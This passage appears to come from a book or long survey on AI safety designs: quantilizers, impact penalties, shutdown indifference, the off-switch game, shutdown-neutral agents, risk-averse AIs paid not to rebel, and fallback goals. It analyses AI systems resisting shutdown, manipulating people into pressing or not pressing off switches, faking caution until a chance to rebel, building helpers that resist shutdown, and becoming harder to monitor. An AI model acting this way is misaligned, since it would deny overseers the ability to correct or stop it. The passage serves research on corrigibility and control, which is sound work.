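1. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and multiplies the rest by 1/q so that it adds up to 1. An action it keeps has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, one it discards has Q(a) = 0, and one on the boundary falls in between. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
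2. Since c(a) is never negative, Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. The inequality holds even if nobody knows what the costs are. If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else, it bounds the probability of disaster. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

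Suppose a person's actions each have a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster. With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 100,000 per action. That is small, but over 10,000 actions it adds up to as much as 10 percent. The same proof also limits the quantilizer's chance of doing something brilliant. If a person would hit on a certain breakthrough once in a billion actions, the bounds over 10,000 actions are

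| Fraction q | Chance of disaster, at most | Chance of the breakthrough, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitating the person) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

A quantilizer is therefore good for tasks that capable people occasionally manage and would like to do reliably. It is poorly suited to tasks far beyond human ability, such as making the two identical strawberries, because a q small enough to make success likely would also make the safety guarantee worthless.

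Adding up the risk in this way assumes that every disaster comes from a single action, but some come from a combination. An AI that writes a program one character at a time could always choose a character that a person might well have typed, and still end up with a malicious program that no person would have written. With q at 50 percent for each character, the bound on the probability of a given 100-character program is 2^100 (about 10^30) times the probability that a person would write it, which is no protection. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave badly when they make repeated choices. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation, but it treats the hidden cost as a penalty added to the reward, which doesn't cover the malicious program.

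A designer could apply the quantilizer once to the whole series of 10,000 actions. The person's total risk is 0.1 percent, so the quantilizer's is at most 10 percent, even if the danger comes from a combination of actions. But the system then chooses from the best 1 percent only once, so it improves on the person's performance by much less.

The best value of q depends on the hidden cost of the trusted actions. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) calculates a guaranteed value, which is the expected visible utility minus k/q. Here k is an upper bound on the expected hidden cost of the trusted distribution. If the visible utility of the trusted actions is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and k is 0.1, the guaranteed value is 10 − 5q − 0.1/q. Imitating the person (q = 1) guarantees 4.9. Choosing from the best 14 percent guarantees about 8.6, which is close to the maximum, and choosing from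 the best 1 percent guarantees only −0.05.

Carey also notes that the guarantee holds only if the hidden effects are purely harmful, whereas ordinary actions may have large distant effects, both good and bad. Suppose a person's actions cause on average 10 units of unseen harm and 10 units of unseen good. At q = 1 percent, a quantilizer could cause up to 1,000 units of harm and none of the good. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey thinks it is an open question whether any important real task meets the conditions, and that experiments are needed.

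Another old objection to unambitious AI is that it might build an ambitious one, since building a maximiser would be an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted distribution makes it very unlikely. The bound limits how likely this is, provided the distribution is trustworthy.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers can approximate one with a language model by generating n answers and keeping the one with the best score. An answer must be among the n to be chosen, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. The bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q. This method needs no access to the model's internals and takes about n times as much computing. But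 the trusted distribution is then the model itself. If training has given the model a tendency to deceive, choosing the best of 100 answers could make deception up to 100 times as likely, and nothing in the method would reveal this.

### Systems that avoid side effects

A quantilizer makes extreme actions rare without penalising any action. An impact penalty instead lets the AI search for the best action but subtracts from its score for every large change it makes. It is hard to define a large change without listing everything that people care about.

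Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring it by the AI's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and damaging a machine interferes with everything that the machine could make. An AI that keeps many such abilities unchanged will probably also preserve its ability to do what its designers really wanted. They called the method attainable utility preservation. Its penalty for taking action a in situation s is

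Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how much reward the AI could collect from then on if it pursued auxiliary goal i. The AI then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task and λ is the weight on caution. Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, which keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

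One of their test worlds is a small grid in which the agent's direct route to its destination pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good. For illustration, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, so that Scale is 20. Pushing the crate lowers these values to 6 and 8, a penalty of 6, while walking round it changes each by 0.2, a penalty of 0.4. If the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0.9, then with λ at 0.67 the totals are

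- direct route: 1 − 0.67 × 6/20 = 0.80
- detour: 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.4/20 = 0.89

The agent therefore takes the detour. In the real experiments, Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, none of which contained information about side effects. As few as five were enough to protect the crate.

They compared several agents in five such worlds. The full version of their method, which could predict the results of its actions perfectly, passed all five tests. An ordinary learning agent failed three, because it trapped the crate, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises only a loss of reachable states, failed two.

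The agent's behavior depended on the details of the design. One version compared each situation with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In this version, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed, because that restored the original course of events. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed this incentive. The penalty also has to count increases in ability, not just losses. Otherwise an agent could make itself more powerful, or harder to switch off, without being penalized. With λ above 1, the agent never went to its destination.

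The method has two gaps that are hard to see in a grid world. It measures changes in what the AI can do, so it could miss harm to people that doesn't affect the AI's own abilities. It also discourages large beneficial changes as much as harmful ones. Curing a common disease would change how well the AI could achieve a huge number of goals, so the AI would need a low λ or a special exemption to do it. The method also requires an estimate of Qᵢ for every auxiliary goal, which is difficult outside a small world.

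Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, removed the last requirement and applied the idea to language models. They replaced the Qᵢ with scores from weaker models that act as overseers. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. They also replaced the fixed λ with one that changes after every action:

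new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here loss is 1 after a violation and 0 after a safe action, α is the rate of violations the operators will accept, and η is the step size. With α at 5 percent, it takes 19 safe actions to undo the increase in caution from one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations can't exceed α, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof requires that the default action is always safe and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

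They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play a text adventure that offers many chances to lie, steal or hurt people. Five copies of a smaller Claude model watched it, each for a different kind of wrongdoing. The averages over ten games of 100 steps were

| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
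| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

A mild limit therefore did not measurably reduce the reward, while a strict one reduced it by about a quarter. Results varied widely between games, so small differences in reward mean little. The loss was larger in a test on 300 real software problems, where some of the strongest model's solutions contained deliberate security faults. Holding these to a 5 percent target cut the share of problems solved from 29.0 percent to 14.3 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for always choosing the most minimal attempt.

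This version meets several tests for a useful partial solution, because it works on a model whose internals nobody understands, developers can add it after training, and they can tell whether it is working from the rate of violations. But somebody has to notice the violations, and the controller aims for the accepted rate, not the lowest possible one. After a long run of safe actions, it loosens its restrictions until another violation occurs. That is reasonable for white lies in a game but disastrous for a harm that must never happen even once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

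### The cost of competing with unlimited systems

All these limits make an AGI less valuable, so a limited system may lose to an unlimited one that somebody else has built. An oracle has to wait for people to act on its answers, a specialist can't use knowledge from other fields, and a quantilizer is designed to pass over the best plan. Even if the limited system never harms anyone, it won't prevent a disaster that its rival causes.

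The disadvantage is greatest when AI is used to improve AI, because it compounds. If two companies start level, and the one without limits makes its systems 10 percent more capable every month while the cautious one manages 5 percent, the first company's systems will be about three times as capable as the second's after two years. On a separate job, such as finding security holes in software, the limit only causes a delay. If an unlimited AGI could do the job in four months and the limit makes it take three times as long, the cautious company needs a year. Yudkowsky put the likely gap between the first AGI and too many others at three months to two years, so a year would fit within the longest gap but not the shortest.

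A limited system only needs to finish something protective in time, though, and some protective work suits it well. People can check a proof or a repaired piece of software without trusting whatever produced it. Governments could also require every developer to accept the same limit, which would remove the competitive disadvantage wherever they could enforce the rule. They would agree more easily on a mild limit, like the one in the text adventure, than on one that halves the number of problems solved.

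The objection also assumes that an unlimited system would serve the people who built it. If its goals are wrong, they gain no lasting advantage from its power, but they may not know this and will then race as if its goals were right. Evidence that a particular unlimited system can't be trusted could therefore encourage the use of limited designs as much as making them cheaper would.

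## Designs that limit the damage when the goals are wrong

Another group of designs leaves an AI free to plan, learn and act. Their designers assume its goals will turn out wrong and try to keep the result tolerable. The AI might let people switch it off, accept a modest payment instead of trying to seize power, or fall back on a second goal when the first fails. Developers still have to give the AI some preference or rule, so the value of each design depends on how much of the original problem they must solve to make it work.

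### Making an AI accept shutdown

The smile-maximising AI would resist shutdown for the same reason it would resist correction. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. A superintelligent AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so it would have no reason to try.

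*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalized the problem of building a corrigible AI, meaning one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an AI lets people change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs or at least reports broken safety measures. Any system it builds is also corrigible.

They studied a small part of this, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI maximises a utility function, which is a score for every possible outcome. Its designers combine this function from two others: N, which scores the AI's normal work and may contain mistakes, and S, which rewards shutting down. The combination should

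1. make the AI shut down when somebody presses the button
2. give it no reason to prevent the press
3. give it no reason to cause the press
4. make it build only helpers and successors that also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise leave it pursuing N

A fixed reward for shutting down fails because the AI gains by blocking the shutdown button if the reward is too low, and by getting it pressed if the reward is too high. Suppose the AI expects a reward of 100 from its normal work, there is a 50 percent chance that people will press the button, and it can give up 5 either to block the button or to make sure they press it. If the shutdown reward is 60, leaving the button alone is worth 80 and blocking it is worth 95. If the shutdown reward is 140, leaving the button alone is worth 120 and making sure it's pressed is worth 135. With the higher reward, an AI that couldn't reach the button might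 deliberately cause harm to get people to press it.

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts to the AI's situation. If people press the button after the AI has taken action a, it receives S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

The first term gives the AI the utility it could have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Every action is therefore worth E[N | not pressed, a] whether or not anybody presses the button, so the AI won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. The correction doesn't depend on what the AI does after the press, so the AI still prefers to shut down once the button is pressed. This meets the first requirement and, in a sense, the fifth.

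It fails the fourth entirely. Suppose the AI is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. The AI won't do the little extra work needed to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, because the correction compensates it in advance for any loss from a bad shutdown.

The second and third requirements fail more subtly. Suppose that N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An AI that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[N | not pressed] rises to 10 and the AI builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect how the coin lands, but the AI acts as if it did. An AI with no access to the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

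Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but saw no easy fix for the machinery. They also warned against keeping an AI stoppable "at all costs", because it might spend enormous resources checking over and over that people could still stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) nevertheless argues for strict priority, under which no amount of success at anything else can outweigh a shutdown command. Strict priority also needs a definition of shutting down. An AI partway through a construction project could endanger people by stopping its machines at once, but dismantling everything safely might require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

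*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) drops the third requirement and gives the AI shutdown as its goal. If such an AI escaped human control, it would press its own off-button, so the goal works as a tripwire. But it might also manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious, but it would be serious if the AI found it easier to do damage than to reach the button.

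### An AI that defers because it is unsure

Indifference removes the AI's reason to resist people without giving it a reason to listen to them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted an AI that would keep its off switch because the switch was useful to it. Their AI tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

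Suppose the AI thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the best choice because the person allows the action only when it is good. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the AI would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

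If the person wrongly stops a share e of good actions and allows the same share of bad ones, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This value is 4.6 at an error rate of 10 percent and zero at about 43 percent. Above that rate, this AI switches itself off, which is harmless, but an AI that is more confident in its action behaves worse.

| AI's belief that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops deferring | What it does then |
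|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |

An AI is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also used a model in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. But the AI itself judges who is too unreliable to obey. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an AI may be more rational than the person and process data much faster, for example when trading stocks in milliseconds. Such an AI could have good reason to estimate people's error rate at more than 2 percent.

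The danger is greatest when the AI is confident and wrong. Suppose it gives the action a 99 percent chance of being good when the evidence supports only 60 percent, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The AI acts without asking, which is worth −2 on the evidence, while deferring would have been worth 4.6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result from Carey, that an AI with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside this framework. It also repeats a warning from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that if an AI can learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide what to do.

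Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the AI is uncertain about the wrong thing. Their example is an AI that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and keen to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that the AI aims at the person's real interests. But that assumes most of what developers have failed to achieve when an AI's goals are wrong.

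### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Language models already resist shutdown in some artificial tests. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that an unfinished task can trigger this resistance in some leading models, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a shutdown test. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's condition, called POST, is that an agent prefers one trajectory to another only if both are the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. The agent can prefer ten coins to five if it will be shut down at noon either way, but it has no preference between getting five coins before a noon shutdown and ten before a midnight shutdown.

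Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one coin with early shutdown and three coins with late shutdown. Adding a second coin to the first option would make it prefer early shutdown, and it would then try to bring its shutdown forward. An agent with no preference between the original options would stay undecided even with the extra coin, much as a person torn between two careers isn't swayed by an extra ten dollars a month.

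Thornley links this condition to shutdownability through a property he calls Neutrality+. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent collects 2 coins if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, with an even chance of each. It could spend 1 coin to block the button, raising the chance of late shutdown to 99 percent.

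- An ordinary agent expects 6 coins if it leaves the button alone and 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.92 if it blocks it, so it blocks it.
- A neutral agent compares early with early and late with late. Blocking leaves it with 1 coin instead of 2 if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 10 if it comes late, so it leaves the button alone.

The same comparison keeps the agent useful, because it still prefers whichever plan collects more coins at each length.

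To train this, researchers have an agent play the same game several times and reduce its reward whenever it repeats a length. If each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, for example, choosing the long game four times earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while choosing the long and short games twice each earns 3.8. The agent does best by choosing between the lengths at random and playing well whichever it gets. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the two scores researchers use to judge the result. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. An agent that plays each length half the time, collecting the only coin within reach in the short game and three out of four in the long one, scores 0.875 for usefulness.

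Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried the method on simple agents in small grid worlds in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agents could make a game longer by stepping on a button, and the trained ones came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which reports gains in usefulness of 11 and 18 percent. Training also lowered the average probability that a language model would influence its own shutdown, from 62 to 30 percent for a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 percent for a Llama model.

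Roughly halving the problem is encouraging for a first attempt on language models, but a 30 percent chance of interference is far too high for an AI that could do serious harm. Over ten independent opportunities at that rate, the model would have a 97 percent chance of interfering at least once.

The experiments also test whether agents choose randomly between episode lengths, which is slightly different from whether they will accept shutdown. An agent that chooses this way will delay its shutdown half the time when delay requires no sacrifice. The safety argument is that random choice reveals a lack of preference, and that an agent with no preference won't sacrifice anything to resist. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* claims only that this inference is plausible. A network could learn to vary its choices because variety earned a higher score, and still resist a real attempt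 to shut it down.

Two of the problems that defeated utility indifference also affect neutral agents, though less severely. A neutral agent might build helpers that resist shutdown, or arrange to be shut down if it has bad luck. Defenders answer that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide this, so people would probably notice and could train against it. They add that watching for one kind of behaviour is easier than watching for every way of resisting shutdown. Both replies are reasonable as long as people can follow what the agent is doing.

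Even a perfectly neutral agent could pursue a terrible goal until somebody pressed the shutdown button, so people would still need to notice in time that something was wrong. The agent would also have no reason to repair a broken button, because a working one would only change the odds of shorter and longer trajectories, and the agent ignores those odds.

### Making rebellion a bad bet

People could also give an AI a reason to cooperate, instead of removing its reason to resist them. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011), Shulman considered an AI with alien goals that has some chance of defeating humanity but isn't certain to win. People could offer it a safe share of the world's resources in return for good behaviour. An AI that is risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the last, would often accept.

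If the offer is a share s of all resources and a rebellion would win everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, the AI rebels when

p × u(1) > u(s)

where u is its utility. Suppose people offer it 4 percent. An AI with linear utility rebels if its chance of success is above 4 percent. An AI whose utility is the square root of its resources rebels only if its chance is above √0.04, or 20 percent. If both think they would win with a probability of 10 percent, the first gambles and the second takes the offer.

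This assumes that the AI trusts the offer. If it thinks people are only 60 percent likely to keep their word, the square-root AI's threshold falls from 20 to 12 percent. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk about the joint work, Salamon named this as a main limitation and suggested that small promises which people can keep quickly would be easier to believe. The other limitation was the AI's power. Her example was an AI in a box with an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe if it tried to escape. The square-root AI would then need an offer of 64 percent of everything to stay put, even if it trusted the offer completely.

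Salamon and Shulman thought that many AIs would be risk-averse without special training. An AI that wants a fixed number of copies of some genome, and could make them all with a trillionth of the universe's resources, has little use for the rest. One that could use exactly the whole universe would prefer a 10 percent chance of getting it all to a guaranteed trillionth. If an AI wanted vastly more copies than the universe could hold, its best hope might be that strange physics gives access to far greater resources. It could search for such physics with a modest laboratory, so it too might be fairly cautious. The argument is ingenious, but it is a poor reason to rely on the goals that training happens to produce.

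Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) revives the idea and proposes training AIs to have a particular utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. The function levels off at 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more than a moderate sum. Suppose that a rebellion succeeds with probability p, that the AI believes people will pay with probability q, and that either failure leaves it with nothing. The smallest payment that makes it cooperate is

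x = (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p))

With α at 0.01, p at 50 percent and q at 51 percent, x is about 394 dollars. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI's trust rises to 90 percent, 81 dollars is enough. If its trust falls to 50 percent, no sum is enough, because accepting the offer is then no more likely to succeed than rebelling.

The exact degree of caution matters less than one might expect. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about 3.94 million dollars, or about 1,000 dollars a day, which could still be cheap for the labour of a very capable AI. Too much caution is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing 10 dollars to a 51 percent chance of earning 394 dollars.

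Paying an AI to cooperate doesn't work if it is nearly sure it would win a conflict with humans. Forethought hopes instead to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their misalignment or do safety research before a stronger AI arrives. This would help if AGI comes early, because it would give people both a warning and some assistance.

Caution can also make an AI worse at its job, or dangerous. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a hellish future. It might also try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine such risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within fixed rules. Critics add that an AI with real influence over a large company would have to risk large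 sums, so training it for that job would work against training it to be cautious.

### Why nobody can yet make an AI reliably cautious

Developers can easily reward cautious choices between small gambles. They can ask for caution in the document that describes how a model should behave, train the model on hypothetical questions, or pay it small sums according to the lotteries it picks. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) treats caution as part of a model's character. But developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world, so they must hope that caution learned with small sums extends to that situation.

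In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used several methods to make it choose cautiously between small gambles, then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes. According to Forethought's summary, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. A model's answer about a gigantic prize is some evidence of what it would do, but the choice is hypothetical and has no consequences for the model.

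Forethought suggests training a model on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes of up to $100,000. Passing that test would show that the training holds over a hundredfold increase in prize size, but the world economy produces something like $100 trillion a year, a billion times the largest test prize. Rebelling would also be a different kind of choice, since, unlike a lottery, it requires breaking rules and deceiving people.

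A model that already has ambitious goals may also fake caution, choosing the safe lottery every time until it gets a chance worth taking. Forethought hopes to teach caution before a model understands its situation well enough to fake it, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. The experiment shows that caution can be taught quickly, but GPT-4o may have had no ambitious goals that conflicted with it.

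### Second goals and last resorts

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and AI safety, proposed giving an AI a backup utility function that takes over if the primary one fails. Developers might manage to specify a simple, modest backup goal correctly even if they got an elaborate primary goal wrong.

The difficulty is getting the AI to notice that its main goal has failed. A program can detect a goal that is undefined or contradicts itself more easily than one that is clear and consistent but wrong, such as maximising smiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the main goal fails in 60 percent of cases, the AI's test detects a quarter of those failures, and the backup leads to a tolerable future in half of the detected cases. The backup then rescues 7.5 percent of all cases, which would be well worth having if it took little effort to add. But the shutdown problem also applies to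 backups, because an AI still pursuing the wrong main goal has the same reason to disable the test as it has to disable an off switch.

Lukas Gloor, who studies the risk of vast future suffering, argues for measures that only try to prevent the worst outcomes. Futures in which people lose control of AI could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and avoiding the worst of them may be much easier than getting everything right. One example is guarding against near misses, such as a goal with its sign reversed.

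The value of such a measure depends on how bad the worst futures are. Suppose AGI goes well half the time, and one failure in a hundred is of the worst kind. Let a good future be worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a worst case −k. Halving the share of failures that are of the worst kind is then worth 0.0025k, while raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point is worth 0.01 + 0.0001k. The worst-case measure is better if k is above about 4.2. Someone who thinks k is barely above 1 should therefore work on making a good future more likely, while someone who thinks it is 100 should put Gloor's measures first. These measures can also take little work, because checking a sign doesn't require a theory of human values.

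Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further and asked what people could do if they had to launch a superintelligence without knowing how to give it good values. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) proposed having it follow the lead of superintelligences that other civilisations may have built elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. Some of those civilisations may have succeeded in giving theirs good values, and those values may be close enough to human ones.

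In the original version, the AI would copy whatever it believed alien superintelligences would build. This requires a measure of similarity that rates a large person as more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass. In a later version, the AI would work out what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if it could ask them. They might supply a program that carries out the considered wishes of the civilisation that asked, or equally one that serves their own interests.

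Bostrom's new version relies on acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. People would give their AI a side interest in having "cookies" exist in distant parts of the universe. A cookie might be a particular one-megabyte file. An alien superintelligence could make one using almost no resources, and in return the AI would give the alien some influence over its actions. If the alien had any sympathy for humanity, it could use that influence to help people on Earth.

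Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI's utility when its main goal is going well would be

U = N × (1 + γC)

where N is the value of its main goal, C is the share of alien AIs that have made a cookie, and γ is the weight on the side interest. Suppose the main goal has failed, so that the AI only wants paperclips, and it controls 100 billion galaxies. With γ at 0.1, raising C by one percentage point raises U by 0.1 percent, so the AI would give up about 100 million galaxies for it. Bostrom's own figure is a billion, which is ten times what his formula gives. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1 percent of the gains, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 percent of the influence among them. That leaves about 100 galaxies for people by his formula, or 1,000 by his figures, and either would be a vast improvement on extinction.

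The calculation is fragile. If C measured the share of all observable-universe-sized regions that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 contained a superintelligence, no trade could change C enough to matter. The cookie must also be something people can specify and a superintelligence could guess, but other human-level civilisations would be unlikely to find. Bostrom meant the scheme as a fallback in case people run out of time, and it probably rests on more untested assumptions than any other fallback.

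### What still has to work

All these designs leave the choice of good values undone, but none of them escapes the problem of getting something into the AI.

| Design | What developers still have to get right |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An explicit utility function they can edit, and a definition of shutting down |
| Deferring to people | An AI that aims at people's real interests and knows how unsure it should be |
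| No preference about length | Neutrality that survives outside training, and people who press the button in time |
| Risk aversion | Caution that holds at stakes nobody can train on, and promises the AI believes |
| Backup goals | A second goal, and a test for failure that the first goal won't defeat |
| Worst-case measures | Knowledge of what leads to the worst outcomes |
| Hail Mary | An exact utility function, concepts such as "superintelligence", and helpful aliens |

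A commenter on the forum post *Risk-averse AIs* thought this defeated the purpose, arguing that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any set of preferences, and that it would be odd if people could make one pursue paperclips cautiously but couldn't stop it wanting them. Forethought's best answer is that some preferences are easier to teach than others. Trainers can calculate the correct choice between two lotteries exactly, but they often can't tell whether a model has followed a complicated instruction. Caution is also compatible with almost any final goal, and it doesn't have to be instilled to a precise degree. Much the same is true of neutrality about shutdown, which trainers can score by counting how often an agent chooses each length of time before shutdown.

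Thornley's proposal and risk aversion are better prospects than the older designs if general AI arrives early, because researchers have tried both on ordinary language models. Utility indifference and the Hail Mary need a machine with an explicit goal that its makers can write down, and today's developers don't build machines like that.

An easily taught preference could still fail for the same reason as the main goal. Suppose ordinary alignment training fails 20 percent of the time, and so does training in a fallback preference. If half of the failures in each case come from models that fake the behavior their trainers want, both fail about 11 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if the failures were independent. Developers can reduce that overlap by teaching the fallback early in training, before a model understands enough to fake it, but they would have to do this before knowing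 whether the main goal had gone wrong.

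## Measures that can be applied to today's models at short notice

If a developer's next model turned out to be an AGI, there would be no time to redesign it. Its engineers would have to rely on methods that work on an ordinary language model and that they already know how to run. Shah and colleagues wrote Google DeepMind's approach with this situation in mind. It depends on four assumptions:

- AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability
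- nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible
- AI may speed up AI research so much that developers have little time to react
- abilities grow gradually as computing power and research effort grow, without huge jumps

The fourth assumption is the most important, because it lets developers treat a test on one model as evidence about the next. It doesn't guarantee them much time, since computing power and research effort could grow very fast. For example, a two-month test of a safeguard finishes in time to be useful if a new model arrives every six months, but if AI research shortens that interval to one month, two newer models will exist before the test is finished. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to take on some of the safety work.

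Their preference for "anytime" measures excludes slower research that might eventually offer more safety. Their examples are agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified. They still think this research is worth funding, but not as a developer's main plan. That division of labour is sensible, but some of the measures below have become less reliable as models have improved, even though developers can still apply them at any time.

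Developers first try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. The training methods, and the inspections that might reveal whether training has worked, are most closely related to Friendly AI because they concern the model's goals.

### Training on feedback

Developers already use feedback to train nearly all leading language models. In the usual version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback,

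1. the model writes several answers to the same request
2. people judge which answer is better
3. a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements
4. the developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores.

In the version with AI feedback, another model judges the answers against a list of human-written principles. This is cheaper and allows far more judgements. Both versions make a model more useful as well as safer, so developers have commercial reasons to adopt them.

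OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had changed everything from the data in Astra's initial training to the grading of its later training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

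The number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the flagging system detects. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, and the system detected 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would then receive half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests also favoured Astra, which makes it less likely that weaker detection explains the whole drop in flags, but the true reduction in misbehaviour could be less than half.

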